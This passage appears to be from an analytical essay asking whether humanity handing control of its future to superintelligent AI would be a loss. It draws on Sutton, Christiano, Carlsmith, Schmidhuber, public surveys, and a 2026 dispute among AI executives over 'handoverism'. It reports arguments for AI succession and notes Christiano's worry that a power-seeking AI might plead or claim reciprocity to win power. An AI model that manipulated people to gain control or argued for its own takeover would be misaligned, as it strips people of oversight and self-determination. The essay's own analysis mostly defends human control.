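Sutton doubts there is much to lose. He told Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states, and that even citizens often can't control their governments. He also thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change.

He is right about individuals, since a single voter in an electorate of 100 million has almost no chance of deciding the result. But the 100 million together do decide it, and disempowerment would take that joint power away from all of them. People with little power have also been able to gain more. Most British men could not vote in 1800, and no women could vote in parliamentary elections until 1918. Their lack of influence was a reason to extend the vote rather than abolish it for everybody.

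Human rulers are also less secure than superintelligent ones might be. They grow old and die, they depend on soldiers, and they need food and breathable air as their subjects do. An AI government might have none of these limits.

Still, Sutton's reply is partly persuasive. A farmer under a brutal dictator could be much better off under a humane AI government, and Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. Sutton's point also explains why daily life might feel much the same after a handover. But it doesn't favour AI rule in general. Patel replied that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it.

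### What the successors would have to be like

Patel also objected that counting AIs as part of humanity would not settle whether to give them power, because the Nazis were human too. Whether succession is a loss may therefore depend on what the successors are like.

In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano asks when it would be reasonable to hand the future to an AI that does not share human goals. He calls an AI that meets this standard a good successor. He separates two properties that are easy to confuse: being able to suffer, which means people ought to treat the AI well, and wanting things that would make the future good. A sadist, for example, can suffer, so it would be wrong to torture him, but what he wants would not make the future good.

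Christiano feared that people would sympathize with AIs whether or not the AIs deserved it, and might give them power as a result. A chatbot that pleads persuasively could win support without feeling anything or wanting anything good. He also considered a kind of golden rule, under which people might hand power to minds that would have done the same for people if their positions were reversed. But an AI seeking power has every reason to claim that it would have done so.

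In his 2024 essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, Joseph Carlsmith discusses what people and AIs owe one another. He wants people to approach AIs gently, as strangers who may have minds. But he also tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who loved and respected Alaska's grizzly bears and lived among them for many summers until one killed and ate him.

Carlsmith also raises a problem for the view that only human values can make the future good. If a small difference in values is enough to ruin the future, then a human with slightly different values would also ruin it if she had enough power, so anyone who holds this view should distrust nearly everybody. One answer is to share power. Humans with different religions live together under laws that protect each from the others, and Carlsmith suggests that similar norms of tolerance and respect for boundaries could matter between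 humans and AIs. This arrangement would be neither permanent human rule nor a handover to AIs, but it would last only if the stronger side kept to these norms.

### Schmidhuber's conscious machines

Schmidhuber claims that simple conscious machines have existed since 1991. If consciousness is that easy to produce, superintelligent AIs that succeeded humans and filled the galaxy would almost certainly be conscious too. If it is harder, much of their intelligent activity might involve no experience at all.

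In his 2024 BBVA talk, Schmidhuber described such a robot. Like his curious machines, it has one neural network that chooses its actions and another, the world model, that predicts their results. The first network's objective is to maximize pleasure signals and minimize pain signals over the robot's lifetime. These signals are just numbers, negative when the robot hits an obstacle or its battery runs low and positive while it recharges.

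Before it moves, the robot tries out plans in the world model. If one route to the charging station ends in a simulated collision, the robot picks another. Because the world model includes the robot itself, Schmidhuber counts this planning as self-awareness. He believes his old programs already had everything people associate with consciousness.

Most of the dispute is about that last step. The description explains how a robot could represent itself and avoid collisions, but not why a collision would hurt. A negative number doesn't by itself involve pain, since a bank balance can be negative too. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this the hard problem of consciousness. Even a complete account of what a brain or machine does seems to leave open why it feels like anything.

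Scientific theories differ on whether AIs could be conscious. Some link consciousness to a system's model of itself or of its own attention, which is fairly close to Schmidhuber's view. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory implies that an ordinary digital computer has practically no consciousness, whatever program it runs. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that several leading theories associate with consciousness and checked existing AIs for them. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among those AIs and no obvious technical barrier to building one.

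Schmidhuber's claim that the 1991 machines were conscious also creates a problem for his enthusiasm about AIs filling the galaxy. If those machines were conscious in a way that matters morally, researchers have been hurting and deleting conscious beings for decades, and he doesn't talk as if he believes that. A thinner kind of consciousness would give him little reason to celebrate the spread of AIs. Conscious successors could also be miserable if they really feel their pain signals, so he would need some reason to expect more pleasure than pain.

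### A million comfortable years

Suppose AIs take over all government in 2100 and keep a billion people healthy, well fed and entertained for the next million years. Nobody can change the arrangement.

Schmidhuber and Sutton could point out that these people have friends, families and fun, while something much larger flourishes around them. That describes their daily lives fairly, but it leaves out that they live at the AIs' discretion and can't take back control even if they all want to.

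If the people had agreed to the arrangement, their loss would be smaller. But a million years is about 40,000 generations, and a vote in 2100 could express the consent of only one. Parents make choices for their children, but the children can usually undo those choices when they grow up.

The value of the future would depend on what the AIs felt. If trillions of them lived happy lives, the result might be far better than anything humans could have achieved. If they felt nothing, the only happiness in the galaxy would be that of a billion people on one planet, who might have spread much further if they had kept their power. Humans would be in the same position either way, so a wonderful future for AIs could compensate for the loss but not remove it.

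Permanence makes the loss worse, even if life is pleasant to begin with. Suppose that in each good year there is a small chance *q* that the AIs' treatment of people turns bad. If people have no power, it then stays bad. Over *N* years, they can expect about this many good years:

good years ≈ (1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ) / *q*

Now suppose instead that people can correct whatever has gone wrong within ten years. Over a million years, the two arrangements compare like this:

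| Chance of a turn for the worse, per year | Expected bad years without power | Expected bad years with power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 368,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 5,000 | 0.1 |

A yearly risk of one in 10,000 of falling into bad conditions would hardly trouble anyone alive in 2100. But if people have no way to reverse those conditions, they can expect to spend 99% of the million years in them.

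The comparison is too favorable to humans, because people in power cause disasters of their own. If they had a 1% chance of starting one in each good year and took ten years to end it, they would spend about 91,000 of the million years in bad conditions. An AI government would do better only if its yearly chance of going wrong were below about one in five million. Nobody could establish this before handing over power, or do anything about it afterwards if the figure turned out to be wrong.

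Even if every year were pleasant, people would have lost the chance to find something better. If kind machines had taken over England in 1800 and preserved the way of life that most people then thought right, a married woman would still have no control over most of her property. Later generations changed their minds and were able to change the law. If people in a comfortable future lasting a million years rate their lives at 8 out of 10, but could have reached 9 after the first thousand years, they lose a point in each of the remaining 999,000.

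### What the public says

Surveys suggest most Americans don't want machines in a position to take over, although the questions were not about succession itself. Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues surveyed a total of about 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings. About one in five thought some AIs were already sentient, as Schmidhuber does.

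In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of roughly 5,000 American adults, about six in ten said AI should have no role at all in decisions about how to govern the country.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in October. About 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured developing it as fast as possible.

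The words "safe and controllable" make the last result hard to interpret. Someone who rejects any future without human power could choose that answer, but so could someone who would happily live under AIs once they were safe. None of these surveys included the option of a comfortable life under benevolent machines, and the wording of such a question would probably matter a great deal. "Should humanity give up control of its future?" sounds much worse than "Should AIs run the economy if nobody is ever poor again?" It would be useful to put each question to a random half of the same sample, then ask whether people would still agree if the decision were permanent. All three surveys also covered only the United States, although succession would affect everyone.

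### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies began to argue openly about succession in the autumn of 2026. On 22 October, Ball told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the main force in society. He said people shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

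Ball developed the point in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay labeled as his own views. Like people who warn of gradual disempowerment, he expects competition between companies to displace human managers. He accepts that people might benefit greatly if the machines cared about them, but he still considers this an end to human primacy.

In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) gives an example of the attitude Ball had in mind. An employee of a large AI company told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not what he preferred, but that he saw no other option and it was "still much better" than everyone dying. He may be right, but an outcome can be much better than death and still be a loss, as losing a leg is.

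Other executives publicly rejected the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in November that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

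Three days later the news site Axios linked these remarks to Anthropic. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company, who said some employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake, but also that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Supporters of this view say it makes sense for people to hand over authority in the same way that it makes sense for them to drive less once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

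An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and he said that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

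Castro (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished between machines governing people, which he firmly opposed, and machines doing more work on their own, about which he had mixed views. He thought AIs that design drugs or drive cars could save many lives but could also eliminate jobs, and AIs that build their successors might improve faster than people can control. He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

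Amodei's argument from self-determination applies to the million comfortable years because it doesn't depend on the AIs governing badly. His distinction between tasks and government is harder to maintain. Designing a cancer drug is a task, but deciding which patients get it is closer to government, and a hospital may ask the same AI to do both. People who delegated enough tasks of this kind could hand over government without deciding to.

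Some critics did not believe Amodei. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's own writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours one, though this is her impression, not a survey result. Everyone in the dispute had something to gain from it. The companies compete for customers and staff, and Anthropic had gone public only a week before.

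The leaders have not explained how people would stay in charge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that most of them know a handover is unpopular and a poor solution but have no better one. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* goes some way towards that alternative. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which could loosen as safety methods improve, and says the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. OpenAI wants its competitors to make the same commitment, because a limit observed by only one company would mainly affect which of the others built superintelligence first.
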